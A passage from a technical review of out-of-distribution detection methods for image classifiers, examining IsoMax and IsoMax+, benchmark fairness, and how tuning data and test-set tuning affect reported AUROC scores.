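This limits how confident the classifier can get. By the triangle inequality, an image's distances to two prototypes can differ by no more than the distance between the prototypes. The gap between two logits is therefore bounded for any image, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it can grow without limit.

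The ceiling depends on using the plain distance. With squared distances, the gap between two logits would be

$$\lVert f - p_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert f - p_1 \rVert^2 = 2 f \cdot (p_1 - p_2) + \text{constant}$$

which is a linear function of the features, just as in an ordinary final layer. Macêdo and colleagues mention this equivalence, and they also found that squared distances made training less stable and detection worse.

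### The entropic scale

The other part of IsoMax is a constant, the entropic scale E_s, which multiplies the distances during training. If k is the correct class, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E_s \lVert f(x) - p_k \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-E_s \lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert}}$$

The group sets E_s to 10 for training and removes it (sets it to 1) when the network classifies new images. The nearest prototype stays the same, so the prediction doesn't change, but the probabilities become much more even.

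The detector then uses the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero if one class has all the probability and log K if K classes share it equally. The entropic score is the negative entropy, so a low score means the image is probably OOD.

Suppose there are three classes: dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog lies at distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0 from their prototypes, and an OOD picture lies at 1.5, 2.0 and 2.0.

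| | Probabilities with the scale of 10 | Entropy | Probabilities with the scale removed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.53, 0.43, 0.04 | 0.84 |
| OOD picture | 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 1.07 |

The highest possible entropy for three classes is log 3, about 1.10. With the scale, the dog image wrongly has the higher entropy because it is nearly as close to "cat" as to "dog". Removing the scale raises both entropies and, in this example, corrects the order, because the OOD image isn't much closer to any one prototype than to the others.

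With the scale, the network can reach a low loss during training without large distances. The dog's loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. Without the scale, the differences between distances would have to be ten times as large to give the same loss, and the probabilities at inference would be as extreme as in training.

Removing a scale of 10 after training is arithmetically the same as dividing the training logits by a temperature of 10, so it resembles ODIN's temperature step. But IsoMax trains all the weights with the scale in place, whereas ODIN changes the temperature of a network that never had a scale. To check whether this matters, Macêdo and colleagues trained a network with a scale of 1 and applied temperatures of 0.1 and 10 at inference. Both gave worse detection than training with a scale of 10 and then removing it.

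They explain IsoMax using the principle of maximum entropy, which is to prefer the least committed probabilities that fit what we know. They acknowledge that IsoMax doesn't maximise entropy directly, so the principle motivates the method but doesn't prove that it should work.

### What IsoMax+ changes

Macêdo and Ludermir noticed that, with the original distances, an image with a short feature vector tends to get a high entropy and so looks OOD, regardless of its content. Classes whose prototypes are close to zero have a similar problem. IsoMax+ therefore scales the feature vectors and prototypes to length 1 before measuring the distance.

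Two points at length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so IsoMax+ also multiplies all the distances by one number, d_s, which the network learns:

$$z_j = -|d_s| \cdot \left\lVert \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert} - \frac{p_j}{\lVert p_j \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Training still uses the entropic scale of 10. Because the prototypes now need a direction, they start from random values instead of zero.

The detection score, called the minimum distance score, is also new. It is the distance to the nearest prototype, which the classifier already computes to make its prediction, so detection adds almost no computation. The score works poorly with the original loss, IsoMax. On a DenseNet (one of the two common network designs in these papers, along with ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 65.5% with IsoMax and 99.0% with IsoMax+.

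On three of the four classifiers below, the new score accounts for more of the improvement than the new loss does. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three OOD sets.

| Classifier | IsoMax, entropic score | IsoMax+, entropic score | IsoMax+, minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 97.3 |
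| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 88.6 |

The theory about entropy is also less central to IsoMax+. Removing the entropic scale multiplies every distance by the same number, which doesn't change how this score ranks inputs. The loss depends only on the product of E_s and d_s, and the network learns d_s. Setting E_s to 10 therefore fixes the scale at which training starts but not the one at which it ends. Macêdo and Ludermir treat IsoMax+'s lead over ODIN as evidence for training with a scale and then removing it, but their result can support only training with the scale.

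### The fair tables

For the fair comparison, Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets and ResNets from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with either the usual softmax loss or IsoMax. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate and the 300 passes over the data. They tested each classifier on three OOD sets and ran everything five times. No method could use outlier data, tuning or altered images.

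The table gives the share of OOD images that the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images. Both losses use the entropic score. LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

| Trained on | OOD images | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, IsoMax | ResNet, softmax | ResNet, IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 33.1 | 77.1 | 44.5 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 59.7 | 88.1 | 48.0 | 70.3 |
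| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.6 | 94.6 | 53.3 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 24.8 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 23.8 | 49.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.3 | 63.1 | 22.4 | 54.9 |

IsoMax had the higher AUROC in all 18 combinations of network, ID set and OOD set, with about the same classification accuracy. In the 2021 fair table, IsoMax+ beat IsoMax in all 18 combinations, sometimes by a lot. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, for example, IsoMax+ detected 78.2% of house-number images, compared with 29.6% for IsoMax.

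These effects are large, and the design tests the loss cleanly because nothing else differs. The error bars are less convincing. For IsoMax on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, the journal version reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over five runs. Macêdo and Ludermir report nearly the same mean for this combination (78.6%) but a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Gaps of a point or two in the journal version's tables are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

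The group's own losses also had only one competitor, softmax, with scores computed from its probabilities. The plain energy score and the maximum logit score would both have qualified for the 2021 table by the group's criteria. Leaving out the maximum logit is a little awkward because the published code for IsoMax+ computes the minimum distance score as the largest logit, so the natural counterpart on a softmax classifier is its largest logit, not its entropy.

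Including these scores would probably not have changed the winner. Liu and colleagues found that energy improved the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by about one point, and in Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results on CIFAR-100, the maximum logit gained less than a point over MSP. IsoMax's leads on the CIFAR sets are larger than these gains, but the tables don't show its margin over the best turnkey alternative.

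### The unfair tables

The other tables compare IsoMax with methods that need more. The August 2020 version of *Isotropic Maximization Loss and Entropic Score* gives these AUROCs for ResNets with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set:

| Trained on | ODIN | ACET | IsoMax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 85.9 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 87.9 |

In this comparison, ODIN and Mahalanobis were tuned on adversarial examples. IsoMax used none, yet it beat ODIN and ACET on both classifiers. It did clearly worse than Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on CIFAR-100.

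In the journal version, Macêdo and colleagues report results for all 18 combinations. The original IsoMax had a higher AUROC than ODIN in every one, and a higher AUROC than ACET in six of the nine that have an ACET result. Mahalanobis, the strongest competitor, beat IsoMax in 13 of the 18, but by less than two points in eight of those. IsoMax therefore came close to Mahalanobis with far fewer requirements.

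IsoMax+ reversed this, with a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis in 10 of the 12 combinations that Macêdo and Ludermir tested. Its detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold when half the inputs are OOD, was higher in only 7 of the 12.

The journal version also puts add-ons on both losses, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three OOD sets (OE is Outlier Exposure):

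| Classifier | Softmax | Softmax + ODIN | Softmax + OE | IsoMax | IsoMax + ODIN | IsoMax + OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 80.5 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 98.2 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 92.7 | 86.6 | 90.1 | 95.8 | 88.6 |
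| ResNet, SVHN | 94.7 | 95.1 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |

Here ODIN on a softmax classifier beat plain IsoMax in three of six cases, although IsoMax won every comparison with ODIN in the same paper's unfair table. One difference is that the group tuned ODIN on OOD data this time. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's average AUROC is about 79% in the unfair table and 92.7% here. The tuning data may not explain the whole gap, because the unfair table reproduces figures from the competitors' own papers, but whether IsoMax beats ODIN clearly depends on which ODIN results are used.

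Outlier Exposure on a softmax classifier beat plain IsoMax in four of six cases and lost the other two, both on CIFAR-100. The 2021 paper repeats this comparison with IsoMax+ and a different ResNet. Macêdo and Ludermir gave Outlier Exposure as many outlier images as training images and gave IsoMax+ none. The table shows AUROC and, in brackets, the share of OOD images caught.

| Classifier | Softmax + OE | IsoMax | IsoMax+ |
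|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 (94.4) | 97.1 (84.2) | 99.0 (94.6) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.8 (36.4) | 90.8 (46.5) | 97.0 (80.6) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 (82.4) | 95.2 (71.6) | 97.3 (82.8) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.5 (29.1) | 83.3 (22.1) | 88.6 (43.9) |

On CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ and Outlier Exposure catch practically the same share of out-of-distribution images, with the difference well within the standard deviations. On CIFAR-100, IsoMax+ is far ahead. The table has no rows for classifiers trained on SVHN, where Outlier Exposure had reached 99.9% in the journal version. Even so, this is a good result for IsoMax+, since Outlier Exposure had 50,000 additional pictures.

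### The case for comparing like with like

Macêdo and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for IsoMax only among methods that work under the same restrictions. If a competing detector scores two points higher but also has to fit a regression and alter every image, the gain doesn't help a developer who can't run those extra steps.

They also think the competitors' published figures in the unfair tables may be too high. The settings for ODIN, Mahalanobis and ACET, such as the size of the adversarial changes, were chosen using validation images from CIFAR and SVHN that were also used as test data.

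Finally, the argument goes, training methods and inference methods don't really compete, because a loss shapes the classifier that training produces and a method like ODIN works on whatever classifier it is given. On this view, someone willing to accept ODIN's extra tuning and computation should still train with IsoMax first.

The add-on experiments support this for ODIN. ODIN improved IsoMax on all six classifiers, and the combination beat softmax with ODIN on all six. It also had the highest AUROC in the table on both CIFAR-100 classifiers.

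Not every add-on improves IsoMax. Outlier Exposure made it worse on both CIFAR-100 classifiers. The group also tried label smoothing, which trains a classifier to aim for slightly less than full certainty. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised the AUROC of softmax from 91.9% to 94.9% but lowered that of IsoMax from 97.3% to 80.8%. Each combination of techniques therefore has to be tested to see whether the two are complementary.

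When a comparison is labeled unfair because the competitor has extra requirements, it is reasonable to find a win by IsoMax more impressive and to excuse a loss. But without some idea of how large a deficit those requirements would excuse, no result in an unfair table could count against IsoMax.

### Does a constant of 10 count as tuning?

The group chose the scale by experiment. The August 2020 version of *Isotropic Maximization Loss and Entropic Score* compares scales of 1, 3 and 10 on a DenseNet trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images. A scale of 10 performed best, and the group then used it everywhere.

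So OOD data did play a part once, but Macêdo and colleagues found that detection improves as the scale rises and levels off at about 10, regardless of the network or dataset. They suggest that the number of classes matters little because the scale sits inside an exponential, while the maximum entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Letting the network learn the scale made no significant difference.

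This is a good reason for IsoMax users to treat the scale as a constant. A developer with a new dataset can leave it at 10 and, unlike with ODIN, needs no OOD images. A plateau is also better evidence for a default than a single value that happened to work well.

The choice matters a little when reading the results. The scale came from a classifier trained on SVHN, so the SVHN results are not a completely fresh test of it. The test for SVHN classifiers leaves out CIFAR-100 but includes CIFAR-10, which is very similar. The CIFAR results are less affected by this overlap.

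The group also based choices other than the scale on detection performance. The prototypes start at zero because two standard ways of initialising them made detection better in some cases and worse in others. The code computes the probabilities and their logarithms in separate steps, against the usual practice, because this improved detection. None of these choices adds work for the user, but together they required a fair amount of tuning by the developers. Every method is tuned in similar ways, which is one more reason to test the finished method on new data. The journal version leaves large images such as those in ImageNet to future work.

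### The best score for each loss

Macêdo and Ludermir state that they report each loss with the score that worked best for it, which is the entropic score for softmax and IsoMax and the minimum distance for IsoMax+. This seems the right way to compare complete detectors, since a developer would also use the best available score.

Using test results to pick a method's score can make the method look better than it is. That risk is small here because each loss gets one score for all datasets and networks. The minimum distance also beat the entropic score on all four classifiers with results for both, so the choice wasn't based on noise. But the whole gain can't be credited to the loss. When both losses use the entropic score, IsoMax+ beats IsoMax by about a point or less on the two ResNets.

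### The resized test images

The OOD images are a more serious problem. The original Tiny ImageNet and LSUN pictures are larger than those in CIFAR, so the group used versions that other researchers had already shrunk. OpenOOD later excluded these resized files because the shrinking had left visible artifacts, though it still uses Tiny ImageNet in another form. A detector might flag such a picture for its artifacts rather than its content, and would then look better than it is.

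This problem affects two of the three OOD sets for each classifier and all the AUROCs in the 2020 table above. It doesn't affect SVHN, which OpenOOD still uses, so the SVHN rows give a rough check.

On CIFAR-100, the check casts some doubt on the original IsoMax's gains. Replacing softmax with IsoMax more than doubled the share of resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images caught, but hardly changed the share of house numbers caught (24.8% to 23.6% on the DenseNet and 18.0% to 20.2% on the ResNet). On CIFAR-10, however, IsoMax gained more on house numbers than on either resized set, which artifacts can't explain. Even on CIFAR-100, AUROC on house numbers rose by 7 points on the DenseNet and nearly 13 on the ResNet.

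IsoMax+ passes the check more easily. On SVHN alone, its AUROC was two to five points higher than Mahalanobis's for all four classifiers for which the 2021 paper reports both.

Text is another check, because it has no pixels to resize. Macêdo and colleagues trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and used other kinds of text as OOD inputs. IsoMax with the entropic score had an AUROC of 90.0% on film reviews, 82.7% on image captions and 88.2% on business reviews, against 85.4%, 80.9% and 82.5% for softmax with MSP. These gains are smaller than most of those on images.

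It seems likely that IsoMax improves on softmax, and that the resized images make it hard to judge by how much on CIFAR-100. The tables also omit a standard near-OOD test, which uses CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The group that developed IsoMax produced all of these results. Zhang and colleagues ran ten training methods without outlier data for OpenOOD v1.5, but IsoMax was not among them, so we can't tell from that benchmark how it would do on near-OOD images or against energy and the maximum logit on the same network.

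## How much does a result depend on the data used for tuning?

The IsoMax group got much better results from ODIN when they tuned it on OOD data. This raises the question of how much of a detector's score comes from the method rather than the images used to tune it.

### From test data to no tuning

Tuning data can reveal a lot about the test or nothing at all. The table starts with the most generous arrangement.

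| Data used to choose the settings | Examples |
|---|---|
| Images from the OOD test datasets | ODIN and the full Mahalanobis method in their original papers |
| Other OOD images | Tuned post-hoc methods in OpenOOD v1.5 |
| Adversarial or noise images | The full Mahalanobis method in a second version; ReAct on ImageNet |
| ID images only | Generalized ODIN |
| None | MSP; energy with its temperature fixed at 1; IsoMax with its entropic scale left at 10 |

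Zhang and colleagues criticise ODIN, the full Mahalanobis method and OpenGAN for using test data to choose settings. In one passage they also criticise Generalized ODIN for this, although its paper's subtitle includes the phrase "without learning from out-of-distribution data".

A developer can make adversarial and noise images without collecting data, but these images are still a guess about what OOD inputs will look like. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ReAct and of VRA, a related method, tuned both methods for ImageNet on images of random noise.

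Researchers objected to the generous tuning arrangements soon after the methods appeared. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) pointed out that the outliers a detector learns from may differ from those it meets in use. They proposed OD-test, an evaluation scheme that uses one dataset for in-distribution images, a second for the outliers used to set up the detector, and a third for outliers the detector has never seen.

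### How choosing the best setting inflates a score

Part of the benefit of tuning on test data is luck. Suppose all of a detector's settings have a true AUROC of 85%, but a small test set gives each one a measured AUROC of either 84% or 86%, with equal chances. A researcher who tries one setting gets 85% on average. A researcher who tries two and reports the better one gets 86% unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average report is then

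$$0.75 \times 86 + 0.25 \times 84 = 85.5$$

With five settings, all of them come out low only one time in 32, so the average reported result rises to 85.9% even though the detector has not improved.

Real measurement errors have no fixed limit, so the inflation keeps growing as the search covers more settings. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 30 settings looks about 2.0 points too good on average. The best of 210 settings, the number Liang and colleagues tried for ODIN, looks about 2.8 points too good. These are upper estimates, because similar settings produce similar errors on the same images. MSP has no settings to search over, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

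Tuning on the test data can also raise a detector's score without any luck. Suppose setting A has a true AUROC of 90% on house numbers and 80% on textures, while setting B has 82% and 88%. Each averages 85%. A researcher who tunes separately for each OOD dataset uses A for house numbers and B for textures, and reports an average of 89%. New images of house numbers and textures would give the same average. But a developer who doesn't know which kind of OOD input will turn up has to choose one setting and gets an average of 85%.

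### What if everyone tunes on the test set?

Inflated scores would matter less if every method gained equally, because the ranking would stay the same. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this for ordinary classification. They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a set of artificial one-dimensional digits and three language tasks. For each benchmark they took eight types of network and repeated the following procedure 30 times per type:

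1. Split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model that does best on the validation set and the one that does best on the test set.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two on the test set.

The comparison used 36,000 trained models. Using the test set for selection raised accuracy for all 40 combinations of network and benchmark, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 points on one language task. In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

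Tuning on the test set changed rankings more when only one network was tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. When they tuned all of them on the test set, only two did, and in both cases the networks involved had differed by less than the variation between runs. The best network on each benchmark never changed. CIFAR-10 adds little to this evidence because its eight networks were so far apart that only one overtook a rival even when its rivals were tuned on the validation set.

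The result relies on a condition, which Fregonara and colleagues state explicitly: the validation and test images come from the same distribution. They split the accuracy of a setting λ on a dataset D into two parts. A(λ) is its accuracy on the whole distribution, and B(λ, D) is the accidental error from having only a finite sample. Validation set V and test set T will agree about which of two settings a and b is better if the real difference is larger than the accidental ones:

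$$|A(a) - A(b)| > \max\big(|B(a,V) - B(b,V)|,\; |B(a,T) - B(b,T)|\big)$$

In OOD detection, this can fail no matter how many images there are. The tuning outliers and the test outliers usually come from different distributions, so no single A(λ) applies to both. In the example above, setting A really is better on house numbers and setting B on textures, so a larger sample would only make the disagreement clearer.

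They retested the CIFAR-10 models chosen in the two ways on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images collected to match the original dataset. The advantage from tuning on the test set was no longer distinguishable from noise, as we would expect if it was luck. By contrast, ODIN's advantage from using a separate ε for each OOD dataset could well persist on new images from the same datasets and disappear only on a different kind of OOD input.

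Detectors also differ in how much they can gain from tuning. The networks in these experiments all had similar settings to tune and the same budget of 30 trials, whereas detectors range from MSP, with nothing to tune, to methods with seven settings. Fregonara and colleagues used only random search, and they warn that a search that learns from earlier trials could overfit more. Their finding is therefore a reason not to discard old results in which every method used the test data in the same way, but it does not support comparing ODIN tuned on test data with an untuned detector. That kind of one-sided comparison changed the ranking in their own experiments.

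### A search of 330 settings against a search of one

Some recent work still tunes on the test data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 settings in total, on chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of industrial parts. The OOD images contained foreign marks, such as ink on the skin. For each type of mark, they report each detector's results at the setting that worked best on that mark.

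The number of settings tried on a ResNet-18 differed widely between detectors: 330 for nearest neighbours (66 layers times five values of k), 66 for Mahalanobis and one for MSP. Averaging each setting over 25 training runs removes much of the luck, but not the advantage of fitting the setting to a known mark. A hospital that doesn't know what will appear on its images couldn't choose settings this way.

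However, Anthony and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors are better at finding marks that resemble the part of the image the classifier relies on, not which detector is best. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, Mahalanobis had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink. The wide search makes this finding more convincing, because even the best available setting for black ink doesn't close the gap. They also show that with certain layers of the network, red ink is no easier to detect than purple or black, so a study that tried only one of those layers would have missed the effect. The same numbers would be poor evidence that nearest neighbours is a better detector than MSP.

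### OpenOOD's rule

OpenOOD v1.5 allows tuning on outliers, but their classes must not appear in the OOD test data. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet benchmarks. They also set aside ID images, 1,000 for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet. The software picks the setting with the highest AUROC on all these validation images. Each method must use a single setting for all the test datasets, so it can't use one for house numbers and another for textures.

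The rule is still fairly generous. Tiny ImageNet also supplies one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets for ImageNet. The classes differ, but the tuning and test images come from the same collection and share its style. A developer would rarely have tuning images so similar to the OOD inputs that appear in deployment.

Even so, the two best-known early methods did badly. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, ODIN reached an AUROC of 82.87% and Mahalanobis 84.20%, against 88.03% for the untuned MSP. ODIN lost to MSP on near-OOD for all four ID datasets but beat it on far-OOD for all except CIFAR-10, while Mahalanobis lost to MSP in every case.

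The 84.20% for Mahalanobis comes from the basic version, which has nothing to tune and still beat MSP on house numbers in Lee and colleagues' own tests. The reversal must therefore come from something other than tuning data, such as the networks or the test images. The feature ensemble, which does learn from OOD examples, did far worse than the basic version, and its tuning data may well have contributed to that.

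Both the tuning data and the test data for ODIN changed between Liang and colleagues' experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues, who left out the easy resized images and put the harder CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group. Harder test images can't fully explain the difference in ODIN's results, because ODIN also beat MSP on CIFAR-100 in Liang and colleagues' experiments, after tuning on images from the same set.

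The range of settings in the search probably matters too. With a temperature of 1 and no change to the image, ODIN is the same as MSP. If the search had included that combination, ODIN should have done about as well as MSP on validation images from Tiny ImageNet. A five-point loss on a test group that is half Tiny ImageNet would then be surprising.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary temperature scaling, which fits a mild temperature to ID data to make the probabilities more accurate. It beat MSP in all eight comparisons (near-OOD and far-OOD for four ID datasets), although the gain on CIFAR-10 near-OOD was only 0.06 points. This suggests that ODIN's losses come from its more extreme temperature, its changes to the image or both.

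### Changing only the tuning data

To measure the effect of tuning data, an experiment has to keep the classifier, the detector and the test images fixed. Mondal and colleagues did this with OpenOOD's test sets. They tuned several detectors on different OOD datasets from the benchmark and found that the choice of tuning dataset changed the error rates enough to change how the detectors ranked.

They then asked whether a developer could tune without any OOD data. Their idea is to turn some of the classifier's own classes into outliers:

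1. Choose M of the ID classes at random and remove them.
2. Train a new network on the remaining classes. To this network, the removed classes are OOD.
3. Repeat with other random choices, which gives N networks for each value of M.
4. Find the detector settings φ that separate known from removed classes best on average.
5. Apply those settings to the original classifier, which knows all the classes.

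In step 4, they also draw S random samples of known and removed images for each network, so that the result doesn't depend on one sample. The quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}(\varphi;\, \text{network } i,\, \text{sample } j)$$

For CIFAR-10, removing one to five classes, with ten random choices for each number, gave 50 splits and required 50 additional networks. CIFAR-100 required 80 additional networks, ImageNet-200 required 12 and ImageNet-1K required 30.

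They compared this with two sources of artificial outliers that are easier to produce: Gaussian noise at three strengths, and ID images with small adversarial changes in three sizes. They chose the strength or size by the same procedure as M, whereas earlier researchers had presumably picked it by hand.

Their five detectors differ in how much there is to tune. Nearest neighbours, ReAct and ASH have one setting each, while VRA has three. VRA sets small features to zero, adds a constant to medium ones and limits large ones:

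$$h_i' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h_i < \alpha \\ h_i + \gamma & \text{if } \alpha \le h_i \le \beta \\ \beta & \text{if } h_i > \beta \end{cases}$$

PLF, which Mondal helped develop, is more flexible. It passes each feature through a curve of three straight segments, and seven numbers determine the curve's shape.

The next table gives AUROCs for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over all six OOD test sets. The last column uses the Tiny ImageNet outliers that OpenOOD provides. MSP scores 78.6% on the same test without tuning.

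| Detector | Number of settings | Noise | Adversarial images | Removed ID classes | OpenOOD's outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Nearest neighbours hardly depends on the tuning data, and it comes first in every column. PLF comes last when tuned on noise and second when tuned on adversarial images or removed classes. PLF, VRA and ReAct all do worse than MSP, the untuned baseline, when tuned on noise. PLF's worst result was on handwritten digits, where tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 51.75%, close to chance. Tuning on removed classes gave 78.71%.

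More settings plausibly bring more risk of overfitting to the tuning data. A detector with seven settings can closely fit peculiarities of noise images that have little to do with photographs of unfamiliar objects. The number of settings isn't the only factor, though, since ReAct and nearest neighbours have one each and ReAct is far more sensitive to the tuning data.

Mondal and colleagues count how often each source of tuning data gives the best result, and conclude that theirs is consistently better for VRA and PLF. On the CIFAR benchmarks, it was best on 10 of the 12 test sets for each. But it was also best on 10 of 12 for nearest neighbours, where the gains were mostly between a few hundredths of a point and half a point, so counting wins can exaggerate a difference. The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, they write that their source was best for PLF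 on all five test sets, but their table shows that it was best on three and noise was best on the other two. For VRA on the same network, removed classes and noise were each best on two.

### Are ID images a good enough substitute?

Mondal and colleagues also compare their method with OpenOOD's own tuning. They describe the results as generally comparable and suggest that developers can do without OOD tuning data "without an appreciable performance loss". The table shows how many points each detector's AUROC changed when removed ID classes replaced OpenOOD's outliers as tuning data. Each change is averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD on all four ID datasets.

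| Detector | Average change | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | −0.26 | −1.67 (ImageNet-200, far-OOD) |
| ASH | +0.23 | −1.25 (CIFAR-100, far-OOD) |
| ReAct | −0.08 | −1.42 (ImageNet-200, far-OOD) |
| VRA | −1.15 | −3.04 (ImageNet-1K, far-OOD) |
| PLF | −1.26 | −3.37 (ImageNet-1K, far-OOD) |

"Comparable" is a fair description for the detectors with one setting, but it understates the differences for VRA and PLF. PLF's largest fall was from 95.27% to 91.90%, which means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs of images rose from 4.73% to 8.10%. This moved PLF from second to third among the five detectors, behind ReAct.

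The order also changed on CIFAR-10 near-OOD. With tuning on OpenOOD's outliers, PLF (89.74%) and VRA (88.91%) both beat ReAct (87.11%) and MSP (88.03%). With tuning on removed classes, ReAct (87.53%), VRA (87.40%) and PLF (86.75%) all scored below MSP. The differences among these three are within the variation between runs, but PLF's drop of three points is larger than that variation. Whether PLF improves on MSP, the oldest baseline, therefore depends on the data used to tune it.

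The far-OOD losses probably occur because removed ID classes are near-OOD by design. They come from the same collection as the remaining classes, so tuning on them favors fine distinctions. Mondal and colleagues hoped that a detector tuned on such hard cases would also handle easy ones. On ImageNet-1K, PLF improved on near-OOD, from 76.82% to 78.08%, but got worse on far-OOD. Tuning on noise instead of removed classes gave PLF a higher far-OOD average (93.4% against 91.9%) and a much lower near-OOD average (71.2% against 78.1%). VRA fits this explanation less well, because it lost 2.46 points on near-OOD too.

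OpenOOD's outliers are also unusually hard to match as tuning data on ImageNet, because they come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets. Some of PLF's 3.37-point difference may come from this overlap, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. The comparison can't separate this effect from a real weakness of the removed classes as tuning data. Outliers from a collection not used in the test would be a better benchmark.

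The number of classes to remove, M, is also a setting. Mondal and colleagues choose the M at which the tuned detector scores best on fresh samples of known and removed images. Each M creates a different task, so this method may favour the M that makes the simulated outliers easiest to detect over the one that best prepares the detector for real outliers. For PLF on ImageNet-1K, this method led them to remove 150 classes, which gave an average test AUROC of 86.37%. Removing 50 would have given 87.27%. The loss is small, and it suggests that they did not use the test results to choose M.

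The method requires no OOD data, but the developer must have the full training set and train dozens of additional networks. Mondal and colleagues found this manageable for image classifiers of moderate size but acknowledge that it could take a lot of compute for large language models or for tasks that label every pixel.

### Tuning on ID images without retraining

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a much cheaper way to simulate outliers. Their detector, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change, which tends to be more for OOD images. It has one setting, α, which controls how far to even out the lengths of the feature vectors before computing the score:

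$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}}$$

In FOLD, α = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and α = 1 scales every feature vector to length 1. The best value depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, α = 1 gives the best AUROC, 92.46%, but on ImageNet-200 it gives only 62.23%, while a smaller value gives 88.65%. A fixed default for α, like the one IsoMax uses for its entropic scale, would therefore be risky.

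Park and colleagues choose α for FOLD by trying ten values on OpenOOD's validation outliers. For a version called AutoFOLD, they use only ID validation images. They make a masked copy of each image by setting the logit for its true class to minus infinity, as if the network had never learned that class. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, masking changes the softmax probabilities from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Without training another network, AutoFOLD then tries 100 values of α and keeps the one that best separates the original images from their masked copies.

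| AUROC (%) | FOLD, tuned on outliers | AutoFOLD, tuned on ID images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.46 | 92.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.94 | 79.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.65 | 88.37 |
| ImageNet-1K | 85.74 | 84.38 |
| Average | 87.20 | 86.24 |

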